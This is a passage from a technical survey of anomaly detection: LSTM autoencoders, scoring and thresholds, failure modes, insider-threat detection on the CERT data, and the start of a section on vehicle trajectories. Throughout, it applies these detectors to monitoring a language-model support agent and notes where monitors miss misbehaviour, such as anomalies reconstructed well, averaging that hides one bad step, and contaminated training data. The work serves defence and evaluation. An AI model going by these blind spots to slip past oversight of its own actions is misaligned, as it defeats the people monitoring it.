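Here xₜ is the vector for step t, and training sets the weights W, U and b. The network applies the same U at every step, so the influence of an early step is multiplied by U many times before it reaches a late output. If each step shrinks that influence by a tenth, less than 1% is left after 50 steps, and the network can hardly learn connections between steps that far apart.

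The LSTM (long short-term memory) network reduces this problem with a second list of numbers, the cell state c, and three gates that control it:

fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)

gₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell state is passed to h. When f stays close to 1 and i close to 0, a number in the cell remains almost unchanged for many steps. In the support agent's sessions, for example, one cell entry could record that a search has taken place and hold that value until the reply.

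### Encoder, summary and decoder

Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection*, built a detector from two such networks. For a window of L steps, it works as follows:

1. The encoder reads the steps from first to last. Its final hidden state is the summary, which has the same size however long the window is.
2. The decoder starts from that summary. A linear layer turns its state into an estimate of the last step in the window.
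3. The decoder takes that estimate as input and produces the step before it, and so on back to the first.

Running the decoder in reverse means that it begins with the step the encoder read most recently, which is usually the easiest to recover. Training uses only normal windows and minimises the total squared difference between the steps and their copies:

Σ over normal windows Σᵢ ‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x′⁽ⁱ⁾‖²

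During training, the decoder receives the true value of the step it has just estimated. When scoring new data, it receives its own estimate instead, so one bad estimate can make later ones less accurate. A high error at one step therefore doesn't prove that step was abnormal.

Suppose each of the support agent's steps holds only a tool name, and each window is three steps long. An idealised network with a very small summary would rebuild every window as one of the three found in normal sessions (search–read–reply, search–read–read and read–read–reply). The wrong-order session, reply–read–search, differs from each of these in two steps. The loop's window, read–read–read, differs from the nearest normal window in only one step, but it appears five times.

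### From errors to an anomaly score

Some steps are hard to rebuild even when nothing is wrong, so raw errors can mislead. Malhotra and colleagues compare each error with the errors on normal data that they kept out of the weight updates. They take the vector of absolute errors at a step, e = |x − x′|, fit a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ to the errors on the held-out normal windows, and compute

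a = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

With a single feature, this score is the squared number of standard deviations between the error and its normal mean. Suppose normal errors have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the first step of the wrong-order session has an error of 0.6. Its score is (0.6 − 0.1)² / 0.05² = 100. A normal step with an error of 0.15 scores 1. The score also rises when the copy is unusually good, so an error of 0 scores 4.

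With several features, Σ also accounts for correlations between their errors. Suppose the errors on token count and latency have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above their means, the score is about 4. If one is two standard deviations above its mean and the other is two below, the score is 80, because that combination is very rare in normal data.

The autoencoder still does not detect the misdirected reply if the input holds only tool names, because the tool calls are in a normal order. Adding the arguments makes detection possible but not certain. In normal sessions the search and the reply name the same customer, so an efficient summary would store that customer once. The decoder would then rebuild the reply with the customer from the search, and the mismatch with the actual reply would produce a high error. But a network that compresses hundreds of embedding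 coordinates per step may well discard the customer's identity, because one name adds little to the total squared error.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework for teams of language-model agents, uses separate inputs for behaviour and content. One LSTM autoencoder reads execution features such as duration and token counts. Another reads embeddings of what the language models wrote. A third autoencoder, without recurrence, takes the summaries from both. The researchers expect the execution model to respond to repeated steps and early stops, and the text model to respond to departures from the task. They don't model failures to verify the finished work, and such failures may only show indirectly, through an odd token count or latency.

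### The 2016 results

Malhotra and colleagues worked with machines whose sensors miss some of the causes of their behaviour, such as the load on a digger. They tested their method on five datasets: a year of power demand, a space shuttle valve, two engine applications and one electrocardiogram (ECG). Abnormal weeks in the power data had a weekday when demand was as low as at a weekend. For the engines, they assumed that the last few runs before a repair were abnormal and the first few after it were normal. They combined the readings from the engines' 12 sensors into one signal, which kept 72% of the variance for the predictable engine and 61% for the unpredictable one.

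| Dataset | Normal / abnormal windows | Window length | Precision | Recall | F-score | Recall ÷ false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand | 45 / 6 | 84 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 33.0 |
| Shuttle valve | 20 / 8 | 500 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 4.9 |
| Predictable engine | 240 / 152 | 30 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Unpredictable engine | 200 / 456 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.83 | infinite |
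| ECG | 215 / 1 | 208 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.65 | infinite |

The F-scores look good although recall is never above 0.08. They are not F1 scores but values of

F_β = (1 + β²)·P·R / (β²·P + R)

where P is precision and R recall. A β below 1 gives recall less weight, and the researchers chose 0.1 for power demand and 0.05 for the rest. The ordinary F1 scores for the same precision and recall would lie between 0.01 and 0.15.

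Recall is low because the labels mark every reading in an abnormal window as anomalous, even if most of them are ordinary. One abnormal day in a week of power data covers 12 of the 84 readings, so a detector that flagged only that day's readings would have a recall of 0.14. An operator would rather know how many abnormal weeks had at least one alert, and the paper doesn't give that number.

The last column helps estimate precision at a realistic prevalence. If 1% of readings were anomalous, a ratio of 33 would give a precision of 0.25, and a ratio of 4.9 would give less than 0.05. The two infinite ratios mean the detector raised no false alarms in small tests, one of which contained only one anomaly.

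These results showed that the method could work on sensor data. We can't use them to rank it against the other two baselines, because the paper compares it only with an LSTM that predicts future values.

### Labelled anomalies in the threshold

The network trains only on normal windows, but Malhotra and colleagues used labelled anomalies to tune the detector in their 2016 experiments. On every dataset except the ECG, they chose the threshold and number of LSTM units that gave the highest F-score on a validation set of normal and abnormal windows.

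This gives the detector an advantage over one that has no labels. Suppose normal steps score up to 10 and the known anomalies score 60 or more. An engineer with labels can separate them with a threshold of 30, but one without labels can only pick a high quantile of the normal scores, and will accept some false alerts or miss some anomalies as a result. Using labels to choose the network's size matters even more when comparing detectors, because it favours a size at which the known anomalies happen to be hard to rebuild. That can raise the AUROC, which choosing a threshold can't do. A fair test would tune the SVM's ν and γ on the same labelled anomalies, or withhold those anomalies from every detector.

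For the ECG, which had only one anomaly, the researchers set the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the scores on held-out normal data. Later work uses similar rules, but on training error. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) sets the threshold at the mean training error plus a multiple of the standard deviation, for example 2.5. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) starts from the 98th percentile of the training error and then adjusts it. Neither rule needs a labelled anomaly, but a network usually rebuilds its training data better than new data, so thresholds based on training error tend to be too low, which is another reason to set them on separate normal sessions.

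### Anomalies that the network rebuilds well

Reconstruction scoring assumes that a network trained on normal data will reconstruct anything else poorly. The training loss does not enforce this, because it is computed only on normal examples.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct points far from its training data with zero error. At its optimum, such a network keeps d directions in the data, the columns of a matrix V, and rebuilds a centred row vector x as xVVᵀ. For any vector a = kVᵀ, the reconstruction is aVVᵀ = kVᵀVVᵀ = kVᵀ = a, because VᵀV is the identity matrix, so the error is zero. The entries of k can be arbitrarily large, so a can lie arbitrarily far from the training data.

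The support agent's loop is an example of this. Normal count vectors differ only in the number of reads, so a linear autoencoder that compresses each vector to one number uses that number to encode the read count. It can then reconstruct the loop's seven reads as exactly as the one or two in a normal session, so the loop scores no higher.

Unlike this linear network, an LSTM has a hidden state that always lies between −1 and 1, so the linear layer after it can't produce arbitrarily large values. This helps, but many anomalies in agent traces are odd combinations of ordinary values, which the limit doesn't prevent the network from copying.

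Bouman and Heskes also found the problem in nonlinear networks. They trained an image autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched its two-number summary space for points that it rebuilt well. One of these points decoded to a shape that was none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. They deliberately searched for such cases, so the result is little evidence of how often they occur by chance. The result also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits. In some runs, the region of low error disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. An operator without labelled anomalies cannot reliably tell a good run from a bad one.

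Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, repeated the experiment with the other seven digits as anomalies. The network rebuilt the digit 1 with a small error even though it had never trained on a 1. They reduced this problem by adding disturbances to normal images and training the network to return the clean image and keep its output away from the disturbed one. With this and several other changes, the AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.929.

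A common explanation is that the network learns to copy its input without learning what is normal about it. According to *GT-PSSM* (2026), a better fit to the training data can then make detection worse, but in that paper's own model, detection improved as the fit improved. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence of whether a model detects anomalies well or badly.

### Anomalies in the training data

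If the training data contains anomalies, minimising the loss directly trains the network to rebuild them. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on data from a water treatment testbed. They added attack records to the normal training data and kept the validation and test data unchanged. The table gives F1 scores.

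| Detector | Clean training data | Largest drop in any contaminated condition |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder without recurrence | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Adding randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the normal data halved the LSTM autoencoder's F1, to about 0.440. It had been the best detector on clean data, but now performed much worse than the isolation forest.

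The size of the gap is uncertain. The LSTM autoencoder scored windows of 30 readings, and a window counted as an attack if any reading in it did, while the SVM and the forest scored single readings under a different data split. The researchers also picked the injected records individually, so the training windows made from them may not look like a real attack. On clean data the LSTM autoencoder had an advantage, since the researchers tried 216 configurations of it and left the forest near its default settings. The SVM was stable in this test, although six identical loops were enough to move its boundary in the support agent example. The attacks here were varied, which probably made it harder for them to form one tight group that the SVM would accept.

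Some researchers now use an isolation forest to clean an autoencoder's training data. *INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026), a system that monitors a computing cluster, removes the windows that the forest flags and then the 1% of windows with the highest reconstruction error. After this cleaning, the LSTM autoencoder by itself still had an F1 of only 0.480, against 0.490 for the isolation forest and 0.862 for the full system, which also uses job records, physical models and labelled faults.

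Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, apply an isolation forest to the autoencoder's behaviour early in training. After each of the first ten rounds, they measure the cosine similarity between an example and the autoencoder's copy of it. They take the standard deviation of the changes from round to round, because they expect copies of anomalies to fluctuate differently, and remove the examples that the forest flags as outliers on this value. On tables and images, the method kept at least 90% of the normal examples and raised the F1 of the detectors trained afterwards by 11.2% on average. It worked poorly when the data was heavily contaminated, and it removed examples even from clean data.

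Cleaning can only remove what the forest can detect. If the forest takes counts as input, it would leave all of the support agent's wrong-order sessions in the training data, and it might well discard the rare but legitimate session with seven contracts.

### Small summaries and rare normal sessions

*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) notes that an autoencoder may memorise its input if the summary is too large and lose essential information if it is too small. In the digit experiment by Yamaç and colleagues, increasing the summary from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, before any of their other changes.

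Longer sequences make the trade-off harder because the summary doesn't grow with them. The spacecraft detector compresses 64 time steps into 16 numbers. Malhotra and colleagues succeeded with windows of 500 readings, which they took as a sign that the encoder learns a robust model of normal behaviour. But those windows came from the shuttle valve, which repeats nearly the same cycle, so the readings were highly redundant. An agent's trace of 500 tool calls, involving different documents and customers, would be much harder to compress. The decoder would then rebuild normal sessions badly too, and an anomaly would have to produce a larger error to stand out.

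A small summary affects rare normal behaviour first. The training loss adds up errors over all sessions, so a pattern that occurs once in a thousand sessions contributes little, and the network lowers the loss more by using its capacity on common patterns. A detector is supposed to do this to some extent. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the ideal error as one that rises where the training data is less dense. Even an ideal autoencoder would therefore give a high score to a rare but harmless session.

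Kadel and colleagues describe a false alarm of this type in a replay of their cluster's logs. A job started on an idle machine and pushed its power draw from 690 watts to bursts of about 915. The statistical detectors, which include an LSTM autoencoder and an isolation forest, rated the increase abnormal. The system suppressed the alert only because its later stages compared the machine with others running similar work and found that the power draw made physical sense.

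### Averages that hide one bad step

The score in the 2016 paper applies to each step, but an operator often wants one score per window or session. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the squared error averaged over the window as the standard choice.

Averaging errors dilutes one bad step, just as averaging step vectors does. In the earlier example, a step with an error of 0.6 scored 100. If that step is in a window with 29 normal steps whose errors average 0.1, the mean error is 0.117. If errors at different steps are independent, the mean of 30 normal errors has a standard deviation of about 0.009. The window is then less than two standard deviations above normal and scores only 3.3.

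Squaring the errors before averaging helps because it gives a single large error more weight. In the same window, the mean squared error would be nearly twice its normal value. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) uses absolute errors because they are less sensitive to occasional large spikes. That is sensible for a noisy sensor and a lasting fault, but in an agent's trace, a single spike may be the step that sends data to the wrong person.

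Another kind of averaging does less harm because it doesn't mix a step's error with those of its neighbours. When windows overlap, each step appears in several of them. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) averages a step's errors over all the windows that contain it, so the step's score depends less on its position in the window.

Scoring a sequence by its maximum error over steps prevents a single bad step from being averaged out. *Multiple Instance Learning for Detecting Anomalies over Sequential Real-World Datasets* (2022) lists six ways to combine scores and describes the maximum as likely to do best when a single bad item makes the whole sequence anomalous. However, the maximum rises with session length, because a longer normal session has more chances of one large error.

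### Variational autoencoders

An ordinary encoder turns each window into one fixed summary z. A variational autoencoder turns it into a probability distribution over summaries, q(z | x), usually described by a mean and a variance for each coordinate. The decoder works from a random draw. Training minimises

E[−log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term penalises bad copies, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal one. The second term makes the encoder less likely to scatter its summaries widely and leave untested gaps between them. The encoder and decoder can still be LSTMs, and *Recurrent Auto-Encoder With Multi-Resolution Ensemble and Predictive Coding* (2022) classes the LSTM version, like the 2016 model, as a reconstruction method.

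The extra term doesn't guarantee that anomalies will be hard to rebuild. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp images and tested it on blurred ones. It copied the blurred images more accurately than the sharp ones, because its copies tend to lose fine detail and blurred images have little of it. Its AUROC for detecting blur was 0.133, far below chance. A loop of identical tool calls might also be easier to rebuild than a varied normal session.

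### Predicting the next step

An LSTM can also detect anomalies by predicting each step from the ones before it, instead of reconstructing the sequence. DeepLog (Du et al., 2017), a detector for system logs, raises an alert when the next log entry is not among the model's most probable candidates. A natural score is the surprisal, −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the step that occurred.

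The support agent's training set, described earlier, has 200 sessions with one read and 56 with two. After search and read, a good model gives reply a probability of 0.78 and a second read 0.22, which correspond to surprisals of 0.25 and 1.5 (using natural logarithms). It gives almost no probability to a session that opens with reply, so the session with its actions in the wrong order gets a very high score at its first step. The looping session gets a very high score at its third read, long before it ends, whereas an autoencoder can't produce a score until its window is complete.

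*WADE* (Campestrini, Zanero and Kirda, 2026) applies this method to programs that run in a web browser. Its LSTM learns the normal order of function calls and predicts the next one. An attack might make a program skip validation by going straight from authenticating a user to processing data, which is an abnormal transition between two legitimate functions. On 67 programs, the detector missed no attacks and had a false-positive rate of 0.42%. The researchers excluded attacks that change data without changing the sequence of calls, and a misdirected reply would belong to that group.

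In *Trajectory Anomaly Detection with Language Models*, Mbuya, Pfoser and Anastasopoulos (2024) use a transformer to predict the next place in a person's or vehicle's route. They argue that surprisal can identify the abnormal location, while autoencoders typically give one error for the whole route. Autoencoders with averaged scores have this limitation, but the 2016 model scores individual steps.

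Prediction does badly when normal behaviour is unpredictable. Malhotra and colleagues found that their earlier LSTM predictor had higher F-scores than the autoencoder on the three predictable machine datasets, at 0.90 against 0.77 for power demand, 0.84 against 0.81 for the shuttle valve and 0.89 against 0.82 for the engine. The last two comparisons use slightly different values of β. But on the engine whose controls changed constantly, the predictor's precision was only 0.03. The autoencoder's was 1.0 with a recall of 0.01 according to the paper's table, or 0.96 with a recall of 0.18 according to its text. Either way, its precision was far higher, because an autoencoder receives the whole window, including the control changes, and only has to copy it.

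*AER* (2022), which combines prediction and reconstruction, reports that prediction is better at finding single abnormal points, and reconstruction is better at finding values that are abnormal only in context or as a group. For a language-model agent, the order of tools may be fairly predictable while the text of a customer's next message is not, so prediction suits tool names better than message text.

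## Insider-threat detection in records of employees' computer use

An insider threat is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, for example by copying trade secrets before joining a competitor. Detecting insider threats is the older use of anomaly detection that is closest to monitoring an agent's actions. The insider has a valid account, uses permitted tools and does ordinary work most of the time, so only a few actions in a very large log are malicious. Most researchers summarise the log by user-day, which covers everything one person does in a day and is the equivalent of a session.

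### The CERT dataset

Companies rarely release logs of their employees' computer use, so researchers mostly use synthetic ones from CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which produced them with the company ExactData. The logs simulate about 500 days of logins, file copies, emails, web visits and USB-drive use in one large organisation.

Glasser and Lindauer (2013), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe how they generated the data. They modelled the employees' relationships, computers, interests, personalities and job satisfaction, and linked these to one another. Layoffs, for instance, make the remaining colleagues less satisfied, and dissatisfied employees become less punctual. Counter-intelligence experts helped them write the attacks. The latest release, 6.2, has five malicious employees, each following a different scenario:

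- logging in after hours and uploading data to Wikileaks
- looking for a new job and taking data on a USB drive
- stealing a supervisor's password with a keylogger and sending an alarming mass email
- searching other people's computers and emailing files home over three months
- uploading documents to Dropbox after a round of layoffs

The older release 4.2 has many more insiders but only three scenarios.

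| | Release 4.2 | Release 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Malicious employees | 70 | 5 |
| User-days | 330,432 | 1,393,976 |
| Malicious user-days | 966 (0.29%) | 35 (0.0025%) |

Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT dataset. Nearly half used release 4.2 and less than a quarter used release 6.2. Jurišić and Tomičić argue that this has inflated the published F1 scores, because insiders are more common in release 4.2 than in real organisations, where they are about as rare as in release 6.2.

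### Recall at an investigation budget

When malicious days are this rare, even a good detector has very low precision. Researchers can instead measure recall when analysts review only the cases with the highest anomaly scores, up to a fixed number that they have time for. This assumes that an analyst who sees a real attack will recognise it.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and its analysts can review ten user-days each day. Over 100 working days, ten of the 100,000 user-days are malicious, each on a different date. Detector A ranks six of them in the top ten for their date and the other four near the middle of the list. Detector B ranks each of the ten 50th for its date.

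If analysts can review ten user-days a day, detector A has a recall of 0.6 and detector B has a recall of 0. But B has the higher AUROC, about 0.95 against 0.80 for A, because it ranks every malicious day above most of the normal ones. B would be the better choice only if the analysts could review 50 user-days a day.

Precision would be of little use to the company here. Detector A's precision is 0.6%, and even a perfect detector's would be only 1%, because the analysts review 1,000 user-days to find ten. Recall at a budget also gives every detector the same number of alerts, so none benefits from a luckier threshold. Jurišić and Tomičić nevertheless found that few studies report recall at a budget.

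### Neural networks against three baselines

In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues (2017) used release 6.2, in which 428 of 135 million logged events belong to attacks. They left out weekends and reduced each user's activity on each weekday to 408 counts, such as the number of uncommon files copied from a removable drive between noon and 6 p.m.

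They tested an LSTM and a feed-forward network, which has no memory of earlier days, against an isolation forest, a one-class SVM and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA works like the linear autoencoder described earlier and uses reconstruction error as its anomaly score.

The neural networks scored each user-day as it arrived and then adjusted their weights. They used the same weights for all employees, but the LSTM kept a separate hidden state for each person. For every count, the network produced a mean and a variance, and the anomaly score was the surprisal of the actual counts. A large deviation therefore added little to the score if that count normally varied a lot.

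The researchers tried two versions of this score:

next day: a = −log P(xₜ | hₜ₋₁)

same day: a = −log P(xₜ | hₜ)

The same-day version, in which the hidden state hₜ already includes the counts xₜ, worked better than the next-day prediction described in the paper's overview. The best LSTM in this study is therefore a reconstruction model, although it reconstructs only one day's counts, while the autoencoder of Malhotra and colleagues reconstructs a whole window.

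Tuor and colleagues added up the recall at daily budgets of 25, 50, 75 and so on. Dividing their totals by the number of budgets gives the mean recall.

| Detector | Budgets up to 400 | Budgets up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| LSTM, same day | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| LSTM, same day, fixed variance | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| LSTM, next day | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Isolation forest | 0.68 | 0.87 |
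| PCA | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| One-class SVM | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The test period contained only 20 malicious user-days. Across all budgets, the LSTM's lead over the isolation forest is less than half a user-day, and at a budget of 425 the forest and both networks found all 20. We can't tell from these results which of the three is best. Without the learned variances, the LSTM did worse than the forest over the full range of budgets.

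On average, the one-class SVM missed five or six more malicious user-days than the leading detectors, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. However, the researchers tuned its kernel type and ν but left the kernel width γ at its default, and a poorly chosen width can severely degrade an SVM's ranking. They chose each detector's settings by its recall on 27 malicious user-days from the earlier part of the log. This treats the detectors alike, but an operator who has never caught an insider would have no such user-days to tune on.

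The LSTM reached a recall of 0.90 with 250 reviews a day, about 6.5% of all user-days. Over the roughly 70 weekdays of the test period, analysts would have reviewed some 17,500 user-days to find 18 malicious ones, or about one in a thousand.

The LSTM's memory gave it no advantage over the feed-forward network. Tuor and colleagues suspect that the CERT data contain few patterns that unfold over several days. Daily counts also omit the order of actions within a day, so neither network could have used that order.

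### Comparing employees with their own past

An engineer's normal day may look strange next to a salesperson's, so Le and Zincir-Heywood (2021), in *Anomaly Detection for Insider Threats Using Unsupervised Ensembles*, replaced each feature with its percentile among the same person's values over the previous 7, 30 or 60 days. This put the person's history into the input instead of giving the detector a memory.

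Suppose a salesperson who copies at most two files a day to a USB drive suddenly copies 20, while an engineer copies about 50 every day. The engineer looks more abnormal in plain counts. In percentiles of each employee's own history, the salesperson's 20 files are at the top of the range and the engineer's 50 are ordinary. But percentiles discard size, so 20 files and 20,000 would look the same for the salesperson.

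Le and Zincir-Heywood compared four detectors: a feed-forward autoencoder, an isolation forest, LODA and the local outlier factor. LODA projects the data onto many random directions and scores a case by how rare its values are in the resulting histograms. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a case with the density around its neighbours. They trained each detector without labels on 200 randomly chosen employees from the first half of the log, then tested it on the whole dataset. The table gives averages over ten runs on daily data from release 6.2, with a 30-day history for the percentiles.

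| Detector | Recall at a 1% budget: counts → percentiles | AUROC: counts → percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 → 0.43 | 0.952 → 0.974 |
| Isolation forest | 0.06 → 0.16 | 0.924 → 0.960 |
| LODA | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.949 → 0.957 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.751 → 0.948 |

Percentiles helped every detector. For the local outlier factor, using them changed AUROC more than switching to another detector did. Subtracting a person's mean or median from each feature worked much less well. On daily data from release 4.2, it lowered the autoencoder's AUROC from 0.854 to about 0.79, probably because the raw size of a change is noisy. Joining two or three consecutive days into one long vector made little difference.

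Percentiles also made a detector easier to transfer between releases. An autoencoder trained on weekly counts from release 4.2 was barely better than chance at picking out the malicious employees in release 6.2, with an AUROC of 0.511. When percentiles replaced the counts, the AUROC rose to 0.908.

The isolation forest resembles detector B in the earlier example. On weekly percentiles from release 6.2, it had an AUROC of 0.889 but found nothing at a 1% budget, while the autoencoder found two thirds of the malicious weeks. This is compatible with the forest's good results in 2017, because Tuor and colleagues used daily data and averaged over budgets of up to about a quarter of all user-days. In the newer experiments, the forest also came close to the autoencoder on daily percentiles once the budget reached 10%, with a recall of 0.92 against 0.96, but on weekly percentiles it was far behind,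 at 0.53 against 0.97. The forest may do badly at the top of the list because these inputs have hundreds of features, so a person who is slightly odd in many of them can outrank one who is very odd in a few.

Differences in prevalence complicate the criticism of release 4.2. With daily percentiles and a 1% budget, the autoencoder's recall was only 0.12 on release 4.2, against 0.43 on release 6.2, but its precision was about 3.5% on release 4.2 and 0.1% on 6.2. The older release is easier on metrics that depend on prevalence, such as precision and F1, but a given malicious day is no easier to find in it, perhaps because almost 90% of its malicious days belong to job hunters who steal data, one of the subtler scenarios.

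In release 6.2, the autoencoder detected the Wikileaks, keylogger and email cases at false-positive rates of 0.04% or less. Detecting the job hunter required a rate of 3%, and detecting the person who uploaded files to Dropbox required 8%, which would mean investigating more than 1,000 innocent employees. The day the administrator installed the keylogger had a higher anomaly score than 99.99% of the data, but so did a day when an innocent employee opened files and websites at around 10 p.m.

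Neither the encoding nor the detector that did best on the CERT data did best on real logs. Le and Zincir-Heywood also tested the detectors on 30 days of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a team of testers attacked the network. With plain counts and a 1% budget, the isolation forest had the best recall, at 0.35, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder. Percentiles made all four detectors worse and cut the forest's recall to 0.07. The seven-day history may have been too short. The attacks may also have been unusual for any user, in which case comparing each user with their own past discards useful information.

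### What combining detectors added

Le and Zincir-Heywood combined their four detectors in three ways. They averaged the detectors' ranks for each case, took the highest rank, or used voting, which flagged a case if at least two, three or four detectors put it within the budget.

On daily data from release 4.2, requiring three votes gave an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.903 for the best single detector. Across all the datasets, the autoencoder alone, averaging, and voting with two or three votes did not differ significantly. Taking the highest rank did worse, since one mistaken detector is enough to raise an alert. Requiring all four votes also did worse, because it lets one detector block an alert.

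Voting was more useful when the training data contained insiders. The researchers deliberately put up to 70 malicious employees among the 200 used for training. This hardly affected the isolation forest and LODA, but the autoencoder and the local outlier factor deteriorated. The autoencoder still outperformed the other single detectors with up to 30 malicious employees, but these had only about 14 malicious days each, so the contamination was around 1% of user-days. Requiring two votes gave the best or nearly the best result at almost every level. An operator who doesn't know how clean the training data are might reasonably choose voting for this protection, although the whole system then runs only as fast as its slowest detector.

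### A 2025 comparison at one threshold

*Detecting Malicious Insider Threats through Anomaly-Based User Behaviour Analytics in Enterprise Networks* (Ibraheem, Morufat and colleagues, 2025) compared an isolation forest, a one-class SVM and an autoencoder, all trained only on normal records, on a public dataset of simulated insider attacks. The test set had 719 records, of which 42 (5.8%) were malicious.

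| Detector | Alerts | Attacks found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 72 | 29 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Isolation forest | 83 | 21 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One-class SVM | 96 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The researchers conclude that the autoencoder is the best of the three. They don't report how they set the thresholds or tuned the detectors, and the three raised different numbers of alerts. That difference doesn't explain the autoencoder's lead. Raising the other two detectors' thresholds until each gave 72 alerts could not make them catch more attacks, so their recall would be at most 0.50 and 0.45.

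The order could change at other budgets. The paper reports "ROC-AUC" values of 0.813, 0.704 and 0.669, but each equals the average of recall and the share of normal records correctly accepted at a single threshold. They don't measure how well the detectors rank records across thresholds, and we can't compare them with the AUROCs above.

The autoencoder's lead over the isolation forest is also based on eight attacks in a single split of the data, and different settings for the forest or the SVM might eliminate it. The autoencoder's precision would be much lower in a realistic log. It flagged 6.4% of normal records, so at the prevalence of attacks in release 6.2, about one alert in 3,700 would be correct.

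### What synthetic insiders can show

Glasser and Lindauer warned against reading too much into their synthetic data. Tests on synthetic logs can confirm that a detector finds the employees who use USB drives most, but not that heavy USB users are more likely to be malicious, because that link exists in the data only if the designers put it there. The designers had no comparable real logs, so they chose most of the values in their models by judgement. They also found the synthetic logs much cleaner than real data, which contain errors from the sensors that collect them.

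Recall on the CERT data measures how well a detector finds the kinds of attack that the dataset's designers imagined. The false-positive rate is at least as doubtful, because it depends on how varied the simulated employees' normal work is.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, asked five security experts to rate the realism of log entries on a scale from 1 to 5. The CERT logs averaged 1.78, mainly because their text is meaningless, though their daily work pattern looked normal. Logs from a student competition averaged 4.25. The researchers' own dataset, in which language-model agents play the employees of three 20-person organisations, averaged 4.20.

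They also trained four detectors on labelled CERT data and tested them on the simulated offices. Three of them, including an ordinary two-class SVM, flagged every case as an attack. The fourth, which combines an LSTM with an autoencoder, had an F1 of 0.955 on CERT but only about 0.47 on the simulated offices. Both datasets are synthetic, and detectors trained only on normal behaviour, rather than on labelled attacks, might transfer better. Still, the result makes the successful transfer between two CERT releases less reassuring, because both releases came from the same family of simulations.

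Recent work has not settled whether sequence models are worth the added complexity. *Enhancing Insider Threat Detection Using User-Based Sequencing and Transformer Encoders* (2025) keeps each employee's events in order and passes a transformer's reconstruction errors to three outlier detectors. *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery* (2026) uses no sequence model. It explicitly encodes whether each activity occurred, scores separate windows of activity and combines the most abnormal ones. It reached an area under the precision–recall curve of up to 0.84 for finding whole attack campaigns. Jurišić and Tomičić likewise conclude from their review that the choice of features affects detection more than the complexity of the model.

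Making only the attacks artificial partly remedies the problem of unrealistic data. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014), in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, inserted fictional attacks into records of real users' activity. False-positive rates measured on such data are more believable because the normal behaviour is real, but recall still depends on how closely the invented attacks match real ones.

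## Vehicles, taxis and simulated agents

A car produces more regular data than an employee at a computer, because it has a position and a speed at every step and physics limits how fast either can change. Researchers have tested the three baselines and related methods on cars, taxis, ships and game-playing programs, mostly between 2019 and 2024. The rankings are now outdated, but the experiments still show how much a detector's result depends on its features, its training data and the definition of "normal".

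### Abnormal driving in simulated and real traffic

Dangerous driving is rare in recorded traffic, and staging it would endanger people. For *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving*, Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2021) therefore had people drive two cars on a simulated two-lane highway. The researchers recorded 113 normal scenes and 33 abnormal ones, three for each of 11 types, such as tailgating, pushing the other car aside and driving the wrong way. They used 80 normal scenes for training and the other 66 for testing.

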